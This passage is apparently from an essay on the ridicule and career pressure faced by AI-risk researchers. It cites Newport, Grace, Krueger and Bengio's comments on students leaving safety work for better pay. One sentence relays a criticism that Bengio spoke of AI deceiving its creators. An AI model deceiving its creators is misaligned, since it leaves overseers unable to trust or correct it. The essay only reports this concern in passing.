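People who worry about AI risk still face ridicule. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport, a computer science professor, compares people who discuss superintelligence as a certainty to a scientist worried about dinosaurs coming back to life, a worry for which colleagues would "laugh you out of the room". In another essay, Newport calls the employees of one AI company "far too weird" to reform themselves. The complaint that such warnings neglect present harms also continues. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* relays a journalist's criticism that Bengio had talked about AI deceiving its creators but not about fake videos already in circulation or chatbots' effects on mental health.

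The assumption behind the mockery has partly changed. A researcher who mentioned extinction in 2015 risked seeming to have read too much science fiction, but now may seem to have fallen for a company's marketing. Grace reports that people have explained this to her condescendingly, as if she were the one at risk of naively believing what AI companies wanted her to. That is unpleasant, but she doesn't report any further harm.

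University researchers who describe fearing for their careers mostly do so in the past tense, as Krueger did to the Canadian parliament. Bengio describes a different pressure that persists today. He told 80,000 Hours that many of his students seem to agree with him that AI is dangerous, but then they think about their careers, their families and the need for a good salary. When Wiblin objected that safety work pays well by any normal standard, Bengio replied, "But not as much." He finds his students more anxious than those of 10 or 15 years ago, although they can expect far more money. This may be because enormous salaries have become a mark of status.

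These students are giving up safety work for better offers, not hiding an opinion for fear of mockery. But they are also unusually sheltered from mockery, because their supervisor, Bengio, is one of the most famous scientists to have warned of extinction. A student whose professor agrees with LeCun might give him a different reason for leaving safety work.
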